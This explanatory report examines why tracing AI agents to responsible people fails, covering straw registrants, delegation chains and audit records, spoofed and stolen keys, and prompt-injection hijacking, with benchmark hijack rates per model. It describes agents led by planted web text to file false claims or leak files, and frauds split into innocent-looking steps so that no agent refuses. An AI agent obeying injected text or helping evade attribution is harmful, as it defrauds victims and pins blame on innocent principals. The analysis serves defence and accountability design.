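A trace can lead to the wrong person even when the credentials are genuine and the signatures are valid. The fraudster behind the sixty refund claims could pay a student to pass the face check and register the agents, and the trace would end at the student. It would also lead to the wrong person if the fraudster had threatened the student or got a stolen identity past the check.

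The designers of China's system write that every real-name registration scheme has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. Their design makes the problem worse because it checks each person's identity only once, so a straw registrant who passes can then register any number of agents. When another agent is added, the system confirms that the registered person still consents, but not that this person is the one giving the orders.

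They also claim that nobody can frame an innocent principal, because an attacker cannot forge a registration. This guarantee covers only forgery, and they acknowledge that it does not help with straws, whose registrations are real.

Requiring a new identity check for every agent would make it more expensive for fraudsters to use straws. Suppose a straw charges £200 to pass a face check and lend their name, and a fraudster wants sixty agents. With one check per person, the fraudster pays £200, or a little over £3 per agent. With one check per agent at the same price, the total is £12,000, which is more than many refund frauds would bring in. These prices are invented, and a straw would probably charge less for each check after the first. The extra checks would also inconvenience honest users, since someone who starts several agents a day would have to pass a face check each time. The designers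 acknowledge that a check for every agent would protect better against straws, but they kept the single check.

A limit on how many agents each person may register would be less of a nuisance. With a limit of five, the fraudster would need twelve straw registrants instead of one, and any of them could go to the police. Because all of one person's agents share a reference number, the State Information Center could enforce such a limit and look for people with improbable numbers of agents. The designers treat this shared number mainly as a privacy problem, since it lets the center assemble a profile of everything one person's agents are registered to do. They mention that giving every agent a new number would prevent this, but it would make it harder to trace several agents and cancel their credentials. It would also remove the easiest way to spot a straw registrant.

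When an agent is registered under a straw's name, the registry cannot identify the person giving the orders. Its designers leave that to ordinary investigation. A student who was recruited and paid to register is at least a lead, because the payment can be traced, but a victim of identity theft may know nothing. A shell company can act as the straw for a business, since a company register can confirm that a firm exists without showing who really controls it. Hadfield and colleagues do not discuss straws, and nothing in their proposal would keep them out.

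### The privacy objection

Registries that help trace people after a fraud can also make honest people easier to watch. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that identifiers will let different services connect one person's activities. The risk is greater with agents because their instructions reveal more than a browsing history does. A record of visits to airline websites reveals little, but a request for a cheap flight that suits a particular medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out reveals both the condition and the job search. Flanagan also questions how much anyone needs to know, since a service can establish that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it.

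The designers of China's system answer part of this objection. Shops never hold the person's name or reference number, so they cannot sell either or lose them in a breach. But the agent has the same public address everywhere, so services that pool their records can build a profile of it, and sometimes the profile will reveal who the person is. For example, the records of an agent that books appointments for one household more or less identify that household. The designers concede this and argue that no identity system could prevent it.

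New Chinese rules on digital identity will bar services from using identity checks for profiling or targeted marketing, and from unnecessarily linking identifiers to other account data, according to IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026). The rules take effect on 1 March 2027. Registration is voluntary, and the rules encourage the use of these identities for agents. They govern a different scheme from the one in the paper, but both schemes use the police ministry's service to check individuals.

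Misuse by the state is harder to prevent, because bodies of the same government hold both halves of the link, and the government can lawfully compel both. No technical control blocks an improper request, or would stop an authority from matching the two databases in bulk if the law allowed it. The system doesn't notify people when a trace identifies them. Each agency may log its own step, but no one can currently combine the logs to check whether a whole trace was proper, because whoever did so could also identify people. The designers also have not settled which agencies may use the power to cut off all of someone's agents, or how anyone could appeal.

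They also expect pressure for function creep, in which tracing might begin with serious crime and spread to minor infractions and routine surveillance. They propose an independent oversight body with real powers, regular reviews with expiry dates for tracing authority, and published statistics on the number of traces. These are recommendations from people who helped to build the system, and none is in place yet. The first author, Yifan He, runs a company that co-developed the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and other authors work for the State Information Center and CNNIC.

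The designers defend escrow by arguing that the right choice depends on whom people have more reason to fear. Where the main threat is companies that exploit personal data, escrow keeps names away from them. Where the main threat is the state, people should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, as the European Union's digital identity wallets allow. The designers object, however, that a person who can choose to reveal nothing can also avoid accountability, which is a serious gap if that person is a fraudster. They add that escrow is indefensible anywhere that courts do not credibly restrain the tracing authority. They do not judge whether China meets that condition, saying they lack the legal expertise, though a critic could fairly reply that this question matters most.

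### Threshold escrow

Cryptography can split the power to trace an agent to a person among several parties, so that safeguards don't depend on an agency's promise to follow procedure. In a threshold scheme, software encrypts Ms Rao's name when she registers and splits the decryption key into shares. With five shareholders and a threshold of three, any three can decrypt the name together, but two learn nothing about it.

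The secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each holder knowing one other point on the line. Two holders can draw the line and read off the secret, but a single point reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. A parabola takes three points to determine, so it gives a threshold of three, and more complicated curves give higher thresholds.

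The designers of China's system concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than theirs. They did not use one because it would have meant rebuilding the police ministry's national service, which already returned anonymous reference numbers. They add that institutions would have to protect and replace their shares for years, and that a legitimate trace could fail if too few holders were available. They also argue that the state would in practice appoint the holders anyway.

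The holders' independence from one another matters more than their number. To take an invented figure, suppose each holder would give in to an improper request one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five holders give in is then about 0.9%, compared with 1% for two agencies that must both give in, as in the Chinese design. But if all the holders obey a single superior who gives in one time in ten, the chance is 10% in either design. The threshold scheme does have one advantage that this calculation leaves out. As long as the holders keep their shares to themselves, at least three must act on each trace, whereas anyone who obtained both of the Chinese databases could match every record in them.

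Independent holders would therefore have to be people or bodies the government cannot instruct, such as judges with secure tenure, a bar association or an organisation abroad. They could also refuse a proper request, and the more independent they are, the more likely they are to do so.

### Why a trace may stop at a border

Suppose the linen shop is in Britain and the stored proof shows that the agent was registered in China. The shop has good evidence of which agent placed the order, but to learn the name of the person behind it, the shop would need a British authority to persuade a Chinese one to compel two Chinese agencies to identify that person. The designers compare an agent identity to a national identity card, which does not work as a travel document. Countries would have to agree to recognise each other's agent identities or build a separate mechanism, and they have done neither.

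Some refusals would be deliberate. The designers argue that a country whose courts constrain its police should not honour a tracing request from a country whose courts don't, unless the request has been through equivalent checks. Otherwise a government could unmask a critic abroad by accusing the critic's agent of fraud. They predict that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries, and they treat the pattern of future recognition agreements as a test of their framework. Such refusals would also protect real fraudsters who registered in the same country as the critic.

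A private registry of the kind Hadfield and colleagues propose would have the same problem, because it would also be subject to the courts of the country where it operates. A fraudster could pick a registry in a country that ignores foreign requests. The linen shop could accept agents only from registries that its own courts can reach, but it would then turn away honest customers whose agents are registered elsewhere.

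## Responsibility across chains of delegated agents

A registry can identify the person behind an agent, but the agent that caused the harm may belong to somebody who had no part in the original decision. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel. The identifier of the agent that issued the ticket leads to the airline, but to claim a refund, the traveller has to find out which of the three agents changed the request for a cheap flight to business class.

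A delegation chain runs from a principal through one or more agents to the agent that finally acts. An agent with a large job often lengthens the chain by splitting the work among sub-agents, which may be copies of itself. The chain may also extend to another company's agents when part of the job needs an account or tool that only that company has. Each handover can change the instruction slightly, and the person who gave it usually sees none of the handovers.

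### One mailing and four parties

Suppose Ms Rao runs a small firm, Rao Travel, and tells its planning agent to email the spring offer to past customers who agreed to receive marketing. The planning agent hands the job to a sub-agent, which exports 4,200 addresses from the firm's customer database and passes them to an agent run by PostRight, a fictional bulk-email company. PostRight's agent sends the messages, but 900 of the recipients had opted out, and one complains to a regulator.

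The regulator can trace the email to PostRight, but PostRight's identifier says nothing about Ms Rao. Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose that each party record its own part of the work. All the records would carry one shared trace number, and each would point to the record before it:

| Record | Follows | Who makes it | Contents |
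|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Rao Travel's chat system | Ms Rao's instruction: email past customers who agreed to marketing |
| 2 | 1 | Planning agent | Sub-agent may read customer records and send one mailing to past customers, up to 5,000 addresses, until 12:00 |
| 3 | 2 | Customer database | Sub-agent exported 4,200 addresses at 10:05 |
| 4 | 3 | Sub-agent | PostRight's agent may send one mailing to 4,200 addresses, until 11:00 |
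| 5 | 4 | PostRight's mail server | PostRight's agent sent 4,200 emails at 10:10 |

The regulator can trace record 5 back to Ms Rao. Records 1 and 2 also show that things went wrong when the planning agent passed on the job without the consent condition. Kühlewind and Birkholz don't trust agents to describe their own conduct, so they want the database and the mail server to record each request as it arrived. If the sub-agent claimed to have exported only 3,300 addresses, record 3 would contradict it.

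### What the agents carry

Agents gain access to databases and other services by presenting tokens, credentials that usually expire quickly. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use its user's own token, but then the chain of delegation goes unrecorded from the first handover. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because a web page told it to. The log shows an employee making a permitted export, with no sign that a machine was involved.

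RFC 8693, a standard published in January 2020, offers an alternative called token exchange. It extends OAuth, the system behind the prompts that ask people to let one app see their calendar in another. In the mailing, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The planning agent sends an authorization server, the computer that issues tokens, one token for Ms Rao and one for itself.
2. The server checks that this agent may act for her. It issues a new token with Ms Rao in the subject field ("sub") and the planning agent in the actor field ("act").
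3. The sub-agent later exchanges that token, together with its own, for another. Ms Rao is still the subject, but the sub-agent is now the actor, and the planning agent moves to a second actor field nested inside the first.
4. PostRight's agent does the same before it calls the mail server.

The last token would then contain:

```
sub: Ms Rao
act: PostRight's agent
     act: sub-agent
          act: planning agent
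```

Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider the current actor and the token's main fields, and ignore the earlier actors nested in the token. If PostRight had banned Rao Travel's planning agent for sending spam, its mail server could not refuse the mailing on the basis of the nested entry. The history is still useful to an investigator, but services have little reason to notice when part of it is missing.

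The earlier entries are also only as reliable as the server that issued the last token, because that server signs the whole token. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, points out that token exchange gives an outsider no way to verify that the principal stayed the same throughout or that no agent received more authority than the one before it.

Some companies already sell tools that name both the person and the agent in a token. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026), Traefik says its gateway uses such credentials and that the agent can receive less authority than the person has. It also says separately run witnesses can detect whether someone has rewritten the gateway's history. The product relies on the organisation's own identity provider to control permissions, so it suits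 a company supervising its own agents better than a chain of companies that have never dealt with each other.

### Delegation that starts with a person

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, focus on the first link in the chain, between the user and the agent. Under their proposal, Ms Rao would log in with an identity provider, as people do when they click "sign in with" a large technology company. She would register her agent there, or the agent's vendor could do it automatically. She would then issue a delegation token authorizing the agent to do certain limited tasks for her.

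The agent could present this token together with an identity token for Ms Rao, and a service could check both with the provider. The checks would show that the service was dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent was acting for and what that person had allowed. South and colleagues extended OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, because websites already use both.

They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules, which could have prevented the unlawful emails. The planning agent lost Ms Rao's condition, which existed only as words in an instruction. If her delegation token had allowed access only to the records of customers who had agreed to marketing, the database would not have released the other 900 addresses. But the translation can go wrong, and then every later agent would follow the wrong rule.

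Many identity providers know an account holder only by an email address and a password, which is much weaker evidence than the face checks in China's national system.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Reece argues that each handover should be able to reduce an agent's authority but never increase it, and that a stranger should be able to verify this from the token alone. One way to do this is for each agent to add a signed layer to the token.

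Ms Rao's token might let the planning agent email up to 5,000 addresses before 18:00. The planning agent adds a layer that contains the sub-agent's public key and moves the deadline to 12:00. The sub-agent adds a layer with the public key of PostRight's agent, a limit of 4,200 addresses and a deadline of 11:00. PostRight's mail server checks each layer's signature against the key in the layer before it, and checks that no layer loosens an earlier limit. If the last layer allowed 6,000 addresses, the check would fail.

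PostRight's agent can't remove the last layer to regain the larger allowance, because the token without that layer works only with the sub-agent's secret key. The token holds both the delegation history and the authority to act, so an agent that drops the chain loses its permission. By contrast, a server using token exchange can leave out an earlier actor and still issue a working token.

Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company check such a chain from another organisation on the spot while also supporting cancellation and a combined audit trail, and he does not choose one. Cancellation is difficult because Reece wants services to check tokens without contacting the company that issued them. If Ms Rao cancelled her token at 10:08 and PostRight updated its list of cancelled tokens once an hour, the mailing could still go out at 10:10.

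Narrowing also can't catch a mistake that stays within the limits. Each layer allowed at least 4,200 addresses, so the mailing to customers who had opted out would pass. An agent may also be able to act without its token. If the sub-agent found Ms Rao's saved password on the firm's computer, it could log in as her. The token would still accurately record what she delegated, but it would have no connection to what the agent did.

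Ms Rao also never told the planning agent whether it could pass on its authority by involving another company. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank recommends that every grant of authority record whether it can be passed on, along with the principal, the person granting the authority, the actor, the permitted acts and the period of validity. Eichholtzer rated existing public infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but rated its ability to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built".

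### Signed purchase mandates

When Ms Rao asked for two sheets and her agent ordered twenty, the signature on the order could not show what she had wanted. Some payment protocols for agents address this with a purchase mandate, a signed record of what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, began with two main kinds of mandate. A user who is present signs a cart mandate covering the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline.

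The more freedom a user gives an agent, the less the mandate proves about any one purchase. A cart mandate for two sheets at £90 would settle the dispute over the twenty sheets, but an intent mandate for "bed linen under £1,000 by Friday" would not, because twenty sheets at £45 each cost £900, which is within the limit.

Reece would require some high-stakes actions to carry a single-use human approval tied to the exact action and its details. He notes that even this approval does not prove that the person understood what they approved. Asking for approval more often may not help. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the identity programme in NIST's cybersecurity division, warned about "consent exhaustion" in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). If Ms Rao had to approve every handover in every job, she would probably stop reading the requests.

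### What an investigator loses when a link fails

Suppose the planning agent and the sub-agent sign with the same key. The regulator can still trace the mailing to Rao Travel but can't use the signatures to tell which agent did what. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes this limitation in China's national system. Sub-agents that use their parent's connecting software also use its key pair and registration, so a signature can be traced to the parent and its sub-agents as a group but not to any one of them.

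If the aim is to fine Ms Rao, this loss matters little, because she answers for the whole group. It matters more if another company supplied the sub-agent and she wants to show that the sub-agent was at fault. Cancelling the shared key would also shut down every agent in the group. Separate keys would fix both problems, but the Chinese system requires the principal to deliberately register each one, which would be impractical for an agent that starts fifty sub-agents for a one-minute job.

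Tracing is even harder when several customers share a key, as they did with Errand's assistants. If a marketing agency sent PostRight jobs for a hundred firms through one account, the regulator would need the agency's records to find out which firm ordered the mailing.

Now suppose every agent has its own key but the sub-agent keeps no log, so record 4 is missing. The shared trace number still connects PostRight's record of the emails to the database's record of the export and to Ms Rao's instruction. But the regulator has no record of the terms of the handover. If PostRight claims that the sub-agent promised that everyone on the list had consented, Rao Travel has no record to contradict it.

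In the worst case, a sub-agent logs in to PostRight with an API key (a password for programs), and PostRight's log shows an account and a list of addresses but no trace number or earlier agents. If Rao Travel opened the account in its own name, PostRight's customer records will probably identify it. If the sub-agent opened the account that morning under an invented name, the trail may end there. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on a plan to standardise audit records, asked for guidance on chains in which some links use API keys, cookies or other improvised logins.

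Companies may also drop the chain on purpose to protect privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the chain would show PostRight who took part earlier and roughly how large the job was. They suggest replacing it with an opaque identifier wherever a job passes from one organisation to another. That would keep Rao Travel's affairs private, but the regulator would need help from whoever could decode the identifier.

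Even if everyone adopted Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, some gaps would remain. They acknowledge that it does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

### Agents that are copied, merged or deleted

The records also depend on the sub-agent being a single thing that lasts long enough to identify. Flanagan reports that participants at the IETF's November meeting discussed how OAuth's identifiers have blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The difference matters for the mailing because copies of the same planning agent may be serving different people.

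Copying a running agent with its secret key creates two agents that can both produce valid signatures under one identity. In Hood's scheme, each record contains a hash of the one before, so the log would split in two when both copies continued from the same record. The split would reveal that something had happened but not which copy was the original, and there may be no meaningful answer to that. Giving every copy a new key when it starts, and recording which agent it came from, would avoid the problem, but only if the copying software does this every time.

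Merging creates the opposite problem, a single agent with two principals. Suppose Rao Travel's agent and a hotel's agent combine their notes and continue as one agent, which then publishes a misleading joint offer. A token's subject field normally identifies only one principal. Kühlewind and Birkholz provide sample records with space for one preceding record and one party on whose behalf the agent acted. They describe the format as a placeholder, so a later version could allow more. Eichholtzer's list for grants of authority includes whether the parties are acting individually or jointly, which would at least show that the agent had more than one principal.

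A sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds. After its operator deletes it, an investigator can still check its signatures if someone has kept the public key. But unless the operator saved a copy of the agent, the investigator can't inspect its memory or rerun it to see how it interpreted the instruction. An operator that wanted to hide something could delete agents as soon as they finished and describe this as routine cleanup.

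Long-lived agents need a record of how their permissions change. A purchasing agent may work for weeks while managers raise and lower its spending limit, so its current permissions don't show what it was allowed to do on the day of a disputed order. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording each change so that an auditor could reconstruct the agent's authority at any moment.

### The attempt to standardise audit records

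For extra assurance, Kühlewind and Birkholz would let parties attach evidence of what software was running when they made a record. Parties could also register the record in an outside log that accepts only additions, so nobody could later deny that the record existed. Companies would need a common format to combine their records, but none exists yet.

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft backed the request, which listed six areas of overlapping technology, including the work of Web Bot Auth, a group that deals with signed requests. The IETF marked the request as declined on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. The overlap may have been a factor, but that is a guess.

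The IETF held an exploratory session on the subject at its San Francisco meeting, which ran from 14 to 20 November. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions. It allotted half an hour to discussing the scope and draft charter of a proposed working group, and ten minutes to questions for the participants. Neither the agenda nor Flanagan's article on the meeting gives a result, so it is unclear whether the IETF will form the group. The architecture is still an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed.

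### When the record is complete but every step looks harmless

Better records would have helped after the mailing, because one agent made an identifiable mistake. But a principal who splits up a job on purpose can leave records in which nobody appears to have done anything wrong.

The person behind the sixty refund claims could have used a planning agent to delegate parts of the work to agents from three outside companies. The planning agent could have asked the first for a picture of a torn sheet for a staff training guide, the second for a polite letter about a damaged delivery, and the third to open customer accounts for what it described as software testing. It could then have filed the claims itself. Even if all three companies kept perfect records, each company's records would describe an innocent job.

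Together, the records would look suspicious, because they would show a single principal ordering the picture, the letters and the accounts in the same week. But as Reece notes, no single organisation sees the whole of a chain that crosses companies, and the three companies have no reason to compare records before anyone complains. The fraudster can also start each job under a separate trace number, which would leave nothing in the records to link them. The plan would appear only in the planning agent's log, which the fraudster controls.

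An investigator would therefore need something the fraudster can't change from job to job, such as a verified principal behind each request. A registry could supply this, but if each company saw a different pseudonym for the same person, someone with the power to unmask all three pseudonyms would have to match them.

Refusal has the same weakness. An agent designed to refuse illegal requests would probably not help with sixty false refund claims, but it has little reason to refuse a request to draw a torn sheet. Only the planning agent has enough information to refuse, and the fraudster chooses that agent.

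A chain can also cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose one agent shortens the terms of Rao Travel's offer to fit an email, another translates the shorter version, and a third copies the price from the translation into an advert without the expiry date. Customers who book too late pay more than they expected. Even with a record of every change, there might be no single step that was clearly wrong, and a court would have to decide how to divide the blame.

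## Spoofed, stolen and hijacked agent identities

A complete record can still lead an investigator to an innocent person. An attacker can send a request under another agent's name, sign it with a stolen key, or use text to take control of an agent, which then signs and sends the request itself. A name alone is weak evidence, and a careful investigator can often expose a false one by checking where the request came from. Signature checks still succeed after a key theft or a hijacking, so the false attribution is much harder to notice.

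### False names

The easiest way to impersonate an AI agent is to put its name in the User-Agent header, where a visitor can write any name. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026). All of them went to the sign-in page and failed, because attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The security company Cequence counted only about two-thirds as many genuine agent visits that week across five industries. An investigator who relied on the User-Agent name would have blamed the agent's maker for the attack.

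Many AI companies publish the network addresses used by their crawlers (programs that collect web pages), so outsiders can sometimes show that traffic bearing a company's name did not come from that company. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet scanning, checked the addresses of scanners that searched for passwords and keys in July and August 2026 under names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. One forged name exactly matched that of Anthropic's crawler, but none of the scanners' 824 addresses appeared on the four companies' lists. The scanners also never requested robots.txt, the file in which a website states its rules for bots, whereas Anthropic's real crawler requested it more often than any other file.

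In *AI Bot Cosplay*, the security and content-delivery company Fastly describes a similar check across the websites it protects. On 23 September 2026, those sites received about 6.3 million requests from senders that posed as AI bots while looking for private files. About 1,600 addresses sent 94% of the requests, nearly all from one cloud provider, so a single campaign was probably behind most of them.

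It is harder to say what share of traffic under an agent's name is false. DataDome, which sells bot detection, counted 16.4 million false requests under the name of one of Meta's bots in February 2026. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of requests. Cequence reported that 63% of visits claiming to come from Perplexity agents were probing for secrets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. Cequence warned that the figure did not implicate Perplexity. The two companies protect different websites and counted different things.

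*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), an academic study of one institution's web traffic, found much less impersonation. Only 33 of 9,103 visits under the name of Google's crawler looked forged, although the institution's own filters may have removed others. Fastly also found that most AI bot traffic on its network was genuine. The name a visitor gives is therefore usually right for ordinary page visits, but much less reliable when the visitor is probing a login page or looking for passwords, which is when an investigator is most likely to need it.

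Agents can also pass as people. In September, a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day a new stream of automated traffic reached a telecom carrier's website. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. It signed in to accounts, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, and it looked like a customer at a desktop computer. Investigators spotted it when a new version of the browser it used came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated every browser at once.

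That clue works only for a large fleet. If a single agent had ordered a phone fraudulently, the carrier's log would have shown what looked like a customer using a browser.

Signatures let a company disown forgeries sent in its name, but a missing signature doesn't reveal who sent the forgery, and signatures don't help against an agent that claims to be a person. Storing keys in secure hardware, proving which software is running and revoking keys don't help against an impostor that presents no key.

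Even the protection for the named company depends on someone checking. In Fingerprint's *5 Takeaways from the State of AI Traffic in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 300 leaders at banks and other financial firms, 52% said they verified AI traffic only by basic headers. In TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*, the security firm Radware warns that impostors will choose the agent with the weakest verification.

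### Stolen keys

A thief who copies Errand's secret key can sign an order that passes every check the linen shop makes. The shop would have strong evidence that the order came from Errand, and Errand might not know about the theft or the order.

Owners often lose control of keys and passwords. GitGuardian (2026), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. About 1.28 million belonged to AI services, up 81% in a year. Many of the AI-service secrets are API keys, which a customer's software uses to reach a model provider. If a thief ran an agent on a stolen key, the provider's logs would show the owner's account. Security specialists also expose credentials. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a public repository contained administrative credentials for three government cloud servers used by CISA, the US cybersecurity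 agency.

The private keys used to make signatures also leak. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) compared 945,560 leaked private keys with public logs of website certificates, which link a website's name to its public key. It found 2,622 leaked keys whose certificates were still valid in September 2025. Agent companies rely on such keys too, though the keys protect websites and don't sign agents' requests. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* confirmed the leak of a working key for an AI agent platform run by the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. Until the company replaced the certificate, a thief could have impersonated any of the platform's services.

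Revoking a key or credential, which means cancelling it before it expires, should limit the damage, but owners seldom do it. Ferry and colleagues found only 80 revoked certificates, with a compromised key listed as the reason for just three. They sent more than 4,300 emails to the people and organisations affected and received 54 answers. Asking the certificate issuers to act worked much better, and 484 certificates had been revoked by January 2026. Another 1,534 had expired, about three times as many.

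*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) found a similar pattern among certificates that outlived the registration of their domain names. Of these, 96% were never revoked. Revoking the rest cut their median remaining life by 82 days, or 92%. Revocation works well when used, so the bottleneck is noticing the problem and acting on it.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that API credentials exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average, and GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If those credentials had expired after an hour, almost all the copies would have been useless. The maximum lifetime of website certificates is also due to fall to 47 days by March 2029. Renewing a certificate protects against a stolen key only if the owner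 changes the key too. Ferry and colleagues found one leaked key that had been used in 4,614 certificates issued over three years, so a thief holding it could have used each new certificate as it appeared.

Neither measure identifies the signatures a thief has already forged. If someone copies Errand's key on 1 March and Errand cancels it on 20 March, any order signed in between could be genuine or forged, and a customer who regrets a genuine order can blame the thief. The thief can also backdate a forged signature to February, and the shop can detect this only if it recorded when the order arrived.

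Keys held in hardware are much harder to steal. A chip generates the key, signs whatever the computer sends it and never releases the key, so a thief who copies every file on the computer still doesn't have it. An intruder who controls the computer can still use the chip to sign requests for as long as the access lasts. Those forged requests would come from Errand's own machine, so investigators would know where to look for traces of the intruder, but Errand's denial would be less believable.

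Attestation adds evidence about which program is running. The chip signs a digest of that program, and an outsider compares it with the digest of an approved version. If an intruder replaced Errand's program with another, the comparison would fail. But attestation can't detect someone who logs in to the approved program with Ms Rao's password. Kalyanasundaram similarly says in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that identity systems for software are better at identifying a service than at identifying whoever it acts for.

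### Hijacked agents

An agent may treat text in a web page, an email or a shared document as an instruction. In prompt injection, attackers plant text to redirect the agents that read it. Suppose Ms Rao asks Errand's assistant to compare linen shops, and text on one page leads it to send another shop a false refund claim that pays a stranger. The signature is Errand's, the session belongs to Ms Rao and the software is genuine. An investigator would correctly trace the claim to Ms Rao's agent, but she never intended to make it.

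Kalyanasundaram describes a May 2025 demonstration in which researchers used text posted publicly on GitHub to make an AI assistant leak its user's private files. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google searched an archive of the public web and saw malicious cases of indirect prompt injection rise 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found text intended to make agents send money. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, and the 32% rise doesn't show how common the attacks were to begin with.

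PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures how often such attacks succeed against current models doing office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks' goals include stealing data and taking unauthorised control of systems.

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
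| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The margins of error range from about two to seven percentage points, so the ranking of the top few models is uncertain. PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks.

Developers' own tests can give very different results, because the tasks, the attackers and the safeguards around the model all affect them. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests, attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. VentureBeat contrasts a 0.963 robustness score that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% hijack rate that Anthropic published for a browser agent. OpenAI used known attacks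 on one kind of task, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses, so the figures don't show which model was safer.

Even a low hijacking rate matters because one piece of hostile text can reach many agents. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and hijacked every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and 2% follow its instructions, the result is 200 correctly signed requests whose signatures lead to 200 innocent principals, not to the person who wrote the page.

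None of the technical measures that help against impostors and thieves fixes this. The signature is valid and the key is still in its chip. Attestation confirms that the approved software was running, which may make the case against Ms Rao look stronger. Revoking the agent's credentials would stop further harm, but it would also shut down a victim's agent. Tighter permissions are more useful, and Kalyanasundaram argues that they would have limited the damage in the GitHub demonstration.

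Tracing the agent to Ms Rao is still worthwhile. Chan and colleagues note that linking an agent to a legal person can help even when that person is not fully responsible for its actions. Ms Rao may be able to provide the instructions she gave and ask Errand for its logs, which could lead investigators to the page. Whether she should pay for the false claim is a separate legal question. Finding the page's author would require a new investigation, and the author may have left only an anonymous comment on someone else's website.

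### Who gets caught

These failures matter most when the principal wants to avoid being traced. When Rao Travel emailed 900 people who had opted out, nobody at the firm was trying to hide, so accurate records would lead a regulator to it. A deliberate fraudster has reason to borrow a name, buy a stolen key, hijack an agent, recruit a straw principal or sign nothing. According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026), the security company Thales found attackers running their own models that don't identify themselves as AI agents, while verified bots sign their requests.

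Attribution therefore works better on careless people than on those who plan ahead. It is still useful, because careless principals do real harm and will probably take more care if they know someone can trace them. But a fall in traceable offences after a signing scheme starts would not show that crime had fallen, since the remaining offenders might have switched to methods that are harder to trace.

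### Whether services could refuse unsigned agents

Shops and banks could try to shut out offenders by refusing any agent that doesn't sign. To do so, they would first have to tell unsigned agents from people, whose browsers don't sign either.

DataDome tested popular websites with ten kinds of simulated bot and found that 65.3% of the sites detected none of them, while 2.4% stopped or challenged all ten, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). Specialist defences can do better by watching behaviour. At one consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, although about 82% of that traffic looked too human for conventional bot scores to catch. This worked because millions of attempts formed a pattern, which a single fraudulent order would not do.

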